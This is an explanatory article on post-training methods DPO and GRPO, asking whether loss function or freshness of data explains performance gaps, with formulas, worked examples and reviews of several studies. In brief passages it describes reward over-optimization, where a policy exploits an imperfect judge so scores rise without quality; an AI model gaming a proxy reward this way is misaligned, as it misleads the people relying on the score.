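# Loss function or fresh data: what explains the difference between DPO and GRPO

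## How DPO and GRPO learn, and what else changes when they are compared

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are methods for training a large language model after it has been pretrained to predict text. Both make the model more likely to give answers that a judge rates well and less likely to give answers that the judge rates badly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, 2024) introduced GRPO as a reinforcement-learning method that needs less memory than its predecessor.

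Practitioners usually run DPO on a fixed set of answers that existed before training, and GRPO on answers the model has just generated. Comparing them this way therefore changes both the loss function (the formula that turns data into adjustments of the model's parameters) and the age of the data.

DPO and GRPO are both post-training methods, used after a model has been pretrained on raw text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into three parts. Instruction fine-tuning teaches a model to answer in the right format, preference fine-tuning trains it to match human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves it on tasks where a program can check the answer. DPO was developed for preference fine-tuning and GRPO is best known for its use in mathematics, but neither is limited to that use.

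### Policies, responses and scores

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of these steps, a factorization that the survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) sets out in its account of the field's formulas:

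$$\pi(y|x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.18. Real responses have hundreds or thousands of tokens, so their probabilities are tiny, which is why both methods work with ratios and logarithms.

In reinforcement learning, the distribution $\pi$ is called the policy. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, so the policy $\pi_\theta$ changes slightly with every update. After a few hundred updates, the model may almost never produce a response that it produced often at the start. Data become stale as the policy moves away from the distribution that generated them.

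Learning also requires something to judge the model's answers. For problems with a known answer, this can be a verifier, a program that returns right or wrong. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, uses an open-source checker called Math-Verify because a plain string comparison would reject 1/2 where the answer key has 2/4.

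A request for advice or a short story has no answer key. Here the usual judge is a reward model, a second language model that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. People compare pairs of responses, and training fits the numbers $r(x,y)$ to their choices through the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

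Equal scores mean a predicted even split between the two responses, and a lead of 2 means a predicted 88% chance that people choose the higher-scoring one. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves all predictions unchanged, and the derivation of DPO relies on this. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that training hard against it leads to over-optimization, where the score rises but quality does not. For this reason, practitioners keep the policy close to a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started.

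### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues start from the standard goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to achieve a high reward while staying close to the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and is zero when they coincide. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution:

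$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy takes each response's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The trouble is $Z(x)$, the normalizing constant, which is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to estimate in practice. The central step in the derivation is to turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

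$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a statement about preferences that contains no separate reward model. Maximizing the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

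Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The logarithm $h_\theta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable response $y$ is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the difference $h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$, scaled by $\beta$.

Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. Suppose training then makes the preferred response $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one $1/e$ times as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lead is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, and the loss falls to about 0.554. Because the loss depends only on the lead, it can also fall when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability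 falls faster.

The DPO formula does not restrict where the two responses come from. Lanchantin and colleagues count this as an advantage, but they also count it as a weakness that no theorem relates a given drop in the loss to a gain in expected reward.

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, people label them, and training then runs on the finished dataset. Rafailov and colleagues note that people would often rather reuse a public dataset. If the model that produced its responses is not available, they first fit the reference model to the preferred responses to narrow the mismatch between the two models. The data in an ordinary DPO run can therefore be stale, because they come from an early version of the policy, or foreign, because they come from another model. Many comparisons do not separate the two.

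### The GRPO objective

GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default algorithm for this kind of training. PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* removes that network and instead compares each response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt. One GRPO training cycle has four steps.

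1. Take a snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sample a group of $G$ responses from it for each prompt.
2. Score every response with a verifier or a reward model, which gives $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Compute each response's advantage, $A_i = \dfrac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$, and assign it to every token in that response.
4. Update the policy so that tokens with positive advantage become more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable, then return to the first step.

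If $G = 8$ and a verifier marks two responses correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct responses have an advantage of about 1.73 and the incorrect ones about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, only a group with at least one correct and one incorrect response changes the policy.

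The update maximizes an objective that averages a clipped term $c_{i,t}$, less a penalty for drift, over the tokens $t$ of each response and then over the responses $i$ in the group:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{mean}_{i}\;\text{mean}_{t}\,\big(c_{i,t} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big)\Big]$$

$$c_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)$$

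$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token } t \text{ of } y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token } t \text{ of } y_i)}$$

The ratio $\rho$ compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability under the old policy, the snapshot that generated it. Both probabilities take the prompt and the preceding tokens as given. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on a variant of GRPO, explains that the responses come from the old policy, so they are weighted by $\rho$ to approximate the update that responses from the current policy would have given.

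Clipping limits how much a single batch can change the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with positive advantage is more than 1.2 times as probable as in the snapshot, the clipped term is flat, and raising the token's probability further does not improve the objective. For a token with negative advantage, the same happens once its probability falls below 0.8 times the snapshot value. The limit is one-sided because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If a token with positive advantage has dropped to half its old probability, the unclipped term applies and the update can still raise it.

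On the first update after sampling, the policy and the snapshot are the same model, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 responses per question and a single policy update after each round of sampling. Taken literally, this means that clipping had no effect in those runs. Clipping starts to matter when one batch is used for several updates, so this part of the GRPO loss is a way to handle slightly stale data. Lanchantin and colleagues doubt that it carries over soundly from PPO, because the proof for PPO concerns a separate advantage for each token, while GRPO gives the whole response one advantage. They therefore ran GRPO without the correction, on fresh responses only.

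"GRPO" also refers to several formulas, so two papers that each compare DPO with GRPO may be comparing different things. Lanchantin and colleagues don't divide by response length, and they compute the advantage as the reward minus the mean (0.75 and −0.25 in the example above), without dividing by the standard deviation. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call tools while solving mathematics problems, keeps both divisions, scores with a rule-based verifier and omits the KL penalty.

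### From offline to online on one scale

Lanchantin and colleagues use the synchronization interval $s$ to quantify how stale the responses are. It is the number of training updates between one refresh of the generating model and the next. With $s = \infty$, the starting model generates all the responses in advance, and the run is offline. With $s = 100$, the generating model receives the current parameters every 100 updates, so a response is between 0 and 99 updates old when training uses it, and the run is semi-online. With $s = 1$, the current model generates the responses for each update, and the run is online.

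Iterative DPO lies on the same scale. It trains on the whole dataset, uses the resulting model to generate new responses, pairs them, and starts another round, so $s$ is the number of updates in one pass. In the Meta study's instruction-following runs, with 1,000 prompts and 32 per update, a pass takes 32 updates. A pass through its mathematics problems, at 64 per update, would take about 4,000. It is therefore hard to tell from the word "iterative" alone how old the data are.

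*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports $F$, the number of times that a run of $T$ updates collects new preference labels, instead of the interval, which is $T/F$. $F = 1$ is offline training, and $F = T$ is a refresh at every step. The summarization runs last 625 updates, so $F = 2$ means one refresh about halfway through.

In the same paper, Xu and colleagues distinguish "online" from "on-policy", terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. Training is online if new data from intermediate versions of the model enter during training, and on-policy only if the data always come from the current policy. On-policy training is thus a special case of online training, and a run with $s = 100$ is online but not on-policy. GRPO can be on-policy or only online. With four updates per batch, for example, the last three use responses from a policy that has already changed. Meta's labels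 reserve plain "online" for $s = 1$, where the two notions coincide, so the value of $s$ is a safer guide than the label.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses "on-policy" more loosely still. It counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the current model "or a recent checkpoint thereof", and generates them in one batch before training. Such pairs are on-policy at the first update at best, and by the end of the run they are as old as any offline data the same model generated at the start. How much that matters depends on how far the policy has moved. *DeepSeekMath* notes that the trained model closely resembles its starting point early in training, so old and new samples differ little at first and more later.

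### Why the usual comparison cannot identify a cause

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) opens with the common framing that online alignment, such as GRPO, generally does better than offline alignment, such as DPO, and that the field wants to know why. This framing ties each loss to one kind of data, but the losses do not require it. The paper cites both online versions of DPO and offline versions of PPO.

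Making DPO online requires only a small change to the procedure. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the current policy generates $K$ responses per prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair, the DPO loss is computed on that pair, and the cycle repeats with new responses at every step. GRPO generates and scores responses in the same way.

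When a study sets offline DPO against online GRPO, up to five things differ at once.

1. The age of the responses. DPO trains on text from the starting model or from another model, GRPO on text from the current policy or a very recent snapshot.

2. The loss. DPO works on the lead of one response over another, relative to the reference model. GRPO weights each response by its own advantage and limits the change with a clip. The gradients of the two are closer than the formulas suggest when rewards are right-or-wrong.

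3. The reward signal. A preference pair records which response is better and discards by how much, while GRPO receives a score for each response. The judge may differ as well. In the table where *DeepSeekMath* classifies training methods, DPO learns from a rule that checks answers and GRPO from a trained reward model, so even that paper's own pairing changes the judge along with the data and the loss. Meta's study avoids this by giving both methods the same verifier or reward model; for DPO it pairs the highest scorer with the lowest, or on mathematics a random correct response with a random incorrect one.

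4. The generation budget. GRPO in its original form generates 64 responses per question and learns from all of them. DPO learns from two, and on a public dataset the run generates none. Online DPO with $K$ responses adds a complication, since it pays for $K$ and trains on a pair, which means that equal generation and equal training data are different conditions.

5. The treatment of the reference model. In DPO the reference model sits inside the loss. GRPO has it in a separate penalty that some versions omit, and $\beta$ does a different job in each. Either method can keep the reference model frozen or refresh it during training. Xu and colleagues reset it to whichever model generated the latest data. In Meta's mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO refresh it while offline DPO and GRPO do not, so moving along the $s$ scale there changes the anchor too. Names add to the confusion: Liu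 and colleagues use "reference" for the snapshot $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and "baseline" for the frozen starting model.

Loss and age are the two candidates in the dispute, and crossing them gives four possible experiments.

| | Stale responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO loss** | Offline DPO: in the usual comparison | Online DPO: missing |
| **GRPO loss** | GRPO on old responses: missing | Online GRPO: in the usual comparison |

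The usual comparison is between online GRPO and offline DPO, which differ in both the loss and whether the responses are fresh. Suppose online GRPO scores 60 on a test and offline DPO scores 50 (invented numbers). The ten-point difference could come entirely from the fresh responses, entirely from the loss, or from any mixture of the two. Repeating the comparison with more prompts or larger models would not separate them, because both factors would still change together.

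Adding a result for online DPO splits the gap between offline DPO and online GRPO into a part from the data and a part from the loss. If online DPO scores 59, fresh data adds nine points under the DPO loss, and switching to the GRPO loss then adds one more. But the split can depend on which change comes first. If GRPO on old responses scores 45, switching the loss first lowers the score by five points, and fresh data then raises it by fifteen. Both splits are correct, and they differ because GRPO gains more from fresh data than DPO does in this example. Only results for all four combinations of loss and data can show such a difference, and only if the judge, the number of responses and the handling of the reference model stay the same throughout.

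GRPO on old responses is also the hardest combination to define. DPO can use old data without modification, but GRPO includes a ratio between the current policy's probabilities and those of the policy that generated the response. With old responses, an experimenter has to choose whether to keep that ratio, how tightly to clip it, and what to use as the denominator if the generating model's probabilities weren't recorded.

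## Experiments of 2024 that kept the loss and changed only the age of the responses

Three papers from 2024 trained models with the same loss on old and on fresh responses. *DeepSeekMath* used a method that learns only from correct answers. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used DPO itself, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used a close relative of DPO. In all three, training on fresh responses produced the better model. Anything else that changed between the runs could also have contributed to the gain, and in the DPO experiment the judge changed too.

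### Training on correct answers only

*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of every training method it discusses in one form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} GC(x,y,t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is the direction that makes a token more probable. The data source $\mathcal{D}$ determines which responses the model learns from. A positive gradient coefficient $GC$ makes a response's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and zero has no effect. The algorithm computes this coefficient from the output of a third component, the reward function, which is either a rule that checks answers or a trained reward model.

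| Method | Source of the responses | Judge | Gradient coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Starting model | Rule | 1 if correct, 0 if incorrect |
| Online rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Current policy | Rule | 1 if correct, 0 if incorrect |
| DPO | Starting model | Rule | Positive for the preferred response, negative for the rejected one |
| GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | Positive above the group mean, negative below it |

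Rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates responses, discards the incorrect ones and trains on the rest as if they were reference solutions. DeepSeek tested it with both old and fresh responses on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The first two rows of the table differ only in the source of the responses, so comparing them shows the effect of the responses' age for this loss.

On both benchmarks, the two runs scored similarly early in training, and the online run later scored clearly higher. Staleness would produce this timing. But a changing policy may also generate a wider variety of correct solutions than a frozen one, and DeepSeek had no run that separated the effect of variety from that of freshness.

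GRPO then did better than online rejection sampling. *DeepSeekMath* credits the gradient coefficient, because GRPO pushes down poor responses and reinforces good ones to different degrees, while rejection sampling reinforces all good responses equally and doesn't push down poor ones. But the judge also changed, from the rule to a reward model trained on the rule's verdicts, and GRPO did better when the judge gave a reward for each reasoning step than when it gave one for the whole response. The margin between GRPO and online rejection sampling therefore doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone.

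DeepSeek's table lists DPO and the appendix includes a derivation for it, but this experiment did not include it. The reported results cover the two forms of rejection sampling and GRPO with its two kinds of reward, so the paper that introduced GRPO did not test whether it beats DPO. The derivation also uses a variant of DPO that averages the log-ratios over a response's tokens instead of summing them.

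### Online DPO with a language model as judge

Online DPO needs a preference label for every new pair of responses, and human labels are too expensive to collect at that rate. Guo and colleagues note that visible changes in a model's behavior took about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples. They therefore used a second language model to pick the better of two new responses at each step.

The policy in the main experiments was PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of a Google language model, after supervised fine-tuning. The judge was the much larger PaLM 2-L. Offline DPO trained on existing datasets of human preferences for three tasks: summarizing posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. The researchers repeated the summarization experiment with IPO and SLiC, two other losses that learn from preference pairs. Three human raters compared the resulting models and scored each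 response from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean score, online / offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
| Summarization, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

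For the three DPO rows, the researchers picked the best-performing online and offline models, so overtraining offline DPO does not explain the result. Offline DPO does get worse with too much training, though. On summarization, with another Google model, Gemini Pro, as the evaluator, its win rate over the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps, so a comparison that stopped earlier would have missed the advantage.

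The model trained with online DPO also wrote considerably longer responses, which both human and automatic evaluators tend to favor. To account for this, Guo and colleagues grouped responses by length, and online DPO still scored higher within the groups.

The change of judge is a more serious problem. Offline DPO learned from human labels on old responses, while online DPO learned from PaLM 2-L's labels on new ones. When the researchers replaced the judge with PaLM 2-XS, a model the size of the policy, online DPO's mean score on summarization fell to 3.41, slightly below offline DPO's 3.46. Freshness may contribute little, with most of the gain coming from PaLM 2-L's labels, or it may contribute a lot but be cancelled by poor labels. Running offline DPO on the old responses with new labels from PaLM 2-L would help distinguish these explanations.

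The choice of judge can matter a lot. In another run, they trained online DPO with a reward model as the judge, and it won less than 30% of comparisons against online DPO judged by PaLM 2-L. Both versions used the same loss and fresh responses.

The offline responses also came from a different model and stayed fixed as training went on. Guo and colleagues distinguish the distribution shift present before training from the shift that develops during it, but online sampling removes both. Their gain is therefore weak evidence of how much online sampling would help with a dataset generated by the starting model itself, where only the second shift occurs.

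### Ruling out other explanations

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their study to find out why online training outperforms offline training. They point out that the advantage is less obvious than it looks. In a game, an agent that learns by playing gets new information from the true score. In their setup, online training adds new responses but no new human judgments, because its feedback comes from a preference model trained on the same human comparisons that the offline run uses directly.

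They used the IPO loss. In the notation of the DPO loss, and with $\beta$ placed as Guo and colleagues write it, IPO minimizes

$$\Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead over the rejected one grows, but more and more slowly. IPO sets a target for the lead and penalizes leads above or below it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5. Tang and colleagues expected DPO to behave similarly to IPO but did not test it.

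An 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences replaced human raters throughout. It relabeled four public datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from the Chatbot Arena website) and judged the final models. Offline runs trained directly on its labels, while online runs used a 770-million-parameter preference model that had learned from those labels and sometimes disagreed with them. The policies also had 770 million parameters. The offline runs therefore had the more accurate labels, whereas in the PaLM 2 experiment one might suspect that the online runs did. The offline runs also benefited from a search over learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed configuration.

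The two kinds of run can drift from the starting model at different speeds, so the researchers compared them at equal KL divergence from it. Quality rose with distance and then fell, as it does when a policy exploits an imperfect judge. At a given distance, online training generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

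Online training might outperform offline training because it covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the labelled pairs from an online run and used them as an offline dataset. Training on this dataset in its original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting model receives the same batches in the same sequence. They then shuffled the data. The prompts, responses, labels and loss stayed the same, but the policy no longer trained on responses at the point when it was likely to produce them.

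Shuffling the data removed most of the advantage. Performance was little better than in ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. This is the strongest evidence for freshness in the three papers, since neither better labels nor greater variety can explain it. Performance fell only when the order was substantially disturbed, so the data need not be exactly fresh. Lanchantin and colleagues later examined this point with the synchronization interval $s$.

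Offline data might also be worse because weaker models wrote it. To test this, the researchers had the final policy from an online run generate both responses in each pair, and labeled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter judge. Offline training on this higher-quality data improved the starting model only slightly. In further tests, pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better than pairs written entirely by later policies, even when the two responses in the later pairs differed greatly in quality.

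These responses came from a policy further along in training than the learner, so in a sense they were too new. The shuffled dataset also contained responses from both earlier and later policies. Training suffers when the policy that generated a response is far from the policy that learns from it, which usually happens because the response is old.

A policy trained on pairs can also serve as a classifier, with the preferred response being the one whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. Poor classification does not explain why the offline policies wrote worse responses than the online ones. The offline policies reached 60–70% accuracy on the preference dataset, while the online policies stayed at or below chance. Among the offline runs, accuracy had almost no correlation with the quality of the text. A lower loss on a fixed dataset is therefore weak evidence that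 the model has improved.

To test whether pairwise losses caused the gap between online and offline training, Tang and colleagues tried Best-of-2, which trains on the better response in each pair and ignores the other. Online training kept its advantage except on the Chatbot Arena data, where offline training did about as well. They count this as evidence against blaming the loss. However, with Best-of-2, offline training on the shuffled online data roughly matched online training, whereas with IPO it mostly did not.

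The content of the data seems to explain most of the gap for Best-of-2, while for IPO the order of the data matters too. How much stale data hurts performance therefore depends on the loss. DeepSeek's rejection sampling, like Best-of-2, learns only from good responses, so its online advantage may have come from the variety of the data.

**Model size.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters still did better with online training. As size increased, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed on two of three tasks. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly, and the researchers could not tell whether it would level off. The models were small and not state-of-the-art even in 2024, so it is an extrapolation to say that the gap persists in much larger ones.

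### Why old pairs give poor guidance

A pairwise loss acts directly on the two responses in the pair. If the policy rarely produces similar responses, the update can change the policy's usual output only indirectly.

Suppose a policy gives responses A and B a probability of 1% each and all other responses 98% together, and A is labeled as the better response in the dataset. Training can lower the DPO loss by cutting A to 0.5% and B to 0.05%. A's log-probability is then $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ higher than B's, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585. But the model now writes the preferred response half as often as before, and 99.45% of its output is responses that were never compared in the dataset. If the original policy had generated the pair, both responses would have come from the other 98% about 96% of the time, and the label would have applied to text the model actually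 writes.

In Tang and colleagues' runs, the preferred responses in the dataset became less probable in every type of training, and the drop was steepest offline. The offline policies became better classifiers by lowering the probability of the rejected responses even further. In online training, a bad response that becomes common is likely to appear in the next batch, where the judge can mark it down.

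*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the same limit in terms of support, the range of behavior already well represented in the initial model and the preference data. Offline methods cannot move far beyond it. Fresh sampling relaxes this limit but does not remove it, because the judge scores only what the policy produces. In the 7-billion-parameter model of *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples, but not the chance that at least one sample is correct. DeepSeek interprets this to mean that training made correct answers more frequent without adding much fundamental ability.

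The mechanism also has a mathematical form. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, construct a case in which online DPO provably beats offline DPO. There are three possible responses, with true rewards of 24, 12 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. The policy has one effective parameter, $x$, which can range from −4 to 4:

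$$\pi_x(\text{best}) : \pi_x(\text{worst}) : \pi_x(\text{middle}) \;=\; e^{x/2} : 1 : e^{-x/2}$$

This policy cannot rank the responses correctly, so training can only determine which mistake it makes. If $x$ is positive, the best response is the most probable, but the worst is more probable than the middle one. If $x$ is negative, the best response is the least probable.

Offline DPO draws its pairs from the reference model, so the three possible comparisons appear equally often. Comparing the best response with either of the others pushes $x$ up, while comparing the middle response with the worst pushes it down. These effects balance at about $x = 1.5$.

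Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy. As $x$ rises, the middle response becomes rare, and so does the comparison that pushes $x$ down. At the point where offline DPO stops, that comparison makes up only 13% of the pairs with two different responses, compared with a third in the offline data. The upward push is therefore stronger, and $x$ rises to its limit of 4. The table gives the resulting policies, calculated from the paper's equations.

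| | $x$ | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.0 |
| Offline DPO | 1.5 | 59.2% | 13.0% | 27.8% | 15.6 |
| Online DPO | 4 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 20.3 |

Fresh data helps here because the policy has limited capacity, and online sampling uses that capacity on the responses that the policy is likely to give. The proof assumes unlimited data and labels that follow the true rewards through the Bradley-Terry model, even for new responses. Tang and colleagues had no such labels in their online runs. If the policy class can represent the optimal policy, fresh data no longer improves the final result, because Shi and colleagues show that offline DPO also finds the optimum with unlimited data. Language models train on a tiny sample of possible responses, so this result about offline DPO is of limited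 practical use.

A small change to the example removes the benefit of fresh data. If the first two responses both have a reward of 12 and the third has a reward of 0, comparisons between the first two are ties, which pull $x$ back towards zero. Offline DPO then stays at the uniform policy, which has an expected reward of 8.0. Online DPO does too, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its gradient closer to that of the reward objective. Maximizing the true reward directly, with the same restricted policy, leads to $x = 4$ or $x = -4$, with an expected reward of about 9.9. The choice of loss can therefore matter even when DPO has fresh responses, at least when the policy is restricted and the other method has an accurate reward.

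### The missing comparison with GRPO

None of the three experiments compared DPO with GRPO on fresh responses. DeepSeek ran GRPO but not DPO. Tang and colleagues left out policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, because it was unclear how to run PPO on offline data.

Guo and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared online DPO with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a reward model is trained on a language model's labels and then scores the policy's new responses. Online DPO did better when both methods used the same reward model. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always does better when the data are fresh. But the reinforcement-learning method was not GRPO, which DeepSeek published in the same month, and the task was summarization, where no verifier can mark an answer right or wrong. These experiments therefore did not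 show whether online DPO could match GRPO on problems with checkable answers.

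## Meta's experiment with online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO

Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO and online GRPO from the same starting model and with the same judge. They also ran DPO offline and at several synchronization intervals. On mathematics, online DPO scored about as well as GRPO, and both scored well above offline DPO. The two losses differed more on instruction following, where online DPO usually scored higher, though GRPO scored higher on one benchmark under one of the two judging models.

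### Setup

The main runs all start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters that already follows instructions well.

For mathematics, the researchers used NuminaMath, a public collection of problems with reference answers. They removed proofs because a checker of final answers can't grade them, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and synthetic problems because their reference answers may be wrong. Of the remaining 261,440 problems, they set aside 1,980 for validation and another 1,980 for testing. They prompted the model to reason and then give a final answer, within a limit of 2,048 tokens. The results therefore concern fairly short solutions, not the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce.

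For each math problem, both losses need at least one correct and one incorrect response. The researchers estimate that about half of the NuminaMath prompts in each batch don't meet this condition.

For instruction following, the prompts were 1,000 opening messages from WildChat, a dataset of a million user interactions with ChatGPT. An open reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. The runs lasted 1,500 updates, or 48 passes through the prompts.

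Meta ran DPO on mathematics with $s$ = 1, 10, 100 and ∞. On instruction following, it used $s$ = 1, 5, 10 and ∞, because training at $s$ = 100 was too unstable. It ran GRPO only with $s$ = 1.

Unlike in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the starting model wrote the offline responses itself and each task had a single judge, so neither the source of the responses nor the judge confounds the comparison.

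### Results on mathematics

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 sampled solutions per problem, with the paper's error figures in parentheses. Math500 has 500 difficult problems, NuminaMath is the held-out test set, and AMC23 comes from a 2023 school competition.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
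| Offline DPO ($s$ = ∞) | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO ($s$ = 100) | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO ($s$ = 10) | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO ($s$ = 1) | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO ($s$ = 1) | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Online GRPO scores 4.4 points higher than offline DPO on Math500. The online DPO run lets us separate the effect of fresh responses from the effect of the loss function. Fresh responses raise DPO's score by 5.0 points, and replacing the DPO loss with the GRPO loss then lowers it by 0.6. On the NuminaMath test set, fresh responses add 3.2 points and the change of loss subtracts 0.8. On AMC23, fresh responses add 4.1 points and the change of loss adds another 0.7.

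The responses also did not have to be completely fresh, since DPO scored about the same with $s$ = 100 as with $s$ = 1. This is useful because a run with $s$ = 100 and 64 prompts per update can generate responses to 6,400 prompts in parallel while training continues, whereas a fully online run has to generate a new batch before every update.

The experiment doesn't show how old responses can get before they do harm, because it tested no value of $s$ between 100 and ∞. Offline DPO is also the only DPO run in the table that kept its reference model frozen, so some of the five-point difference on Math500 may come from refreshing the reference model rather than the data. The instruction-following runs don't have this second problem.

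### How firm the tie between the losses is

The table's error figures for Math500, 1.1 to 1.6 points, seem too large to be standard errors of the average scores. Each average covers 25,000 graded answers, 50 for each problem, and the standard error over that many independent right-or-wrong answers can't exceed 0.32 points. The figures more likely describe how much the score varies from one pass through the test to the next. If so, the standard error of the 50-pass average is only about 0.2 points, and the 0.6-point difference between online DPO and GRPO may well be a real difference between those two trained models.

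Random variation between training runs matters more for the comparison of the losses. Training with another random seed would give a somewhat different model for each method, and the reported errors don't include this variation. The table gives a hint of its size. DPO at $s$ = 10 scored 57.2 on Math500, below both the staler run at $s$ = 100 and the fresher one at $s$ = 1. Staleness can't easily explain this dip, so chance differences between runs are probably the cause. The dip is about 1.5 points, more than twice the difference between online DPO and GRPO.

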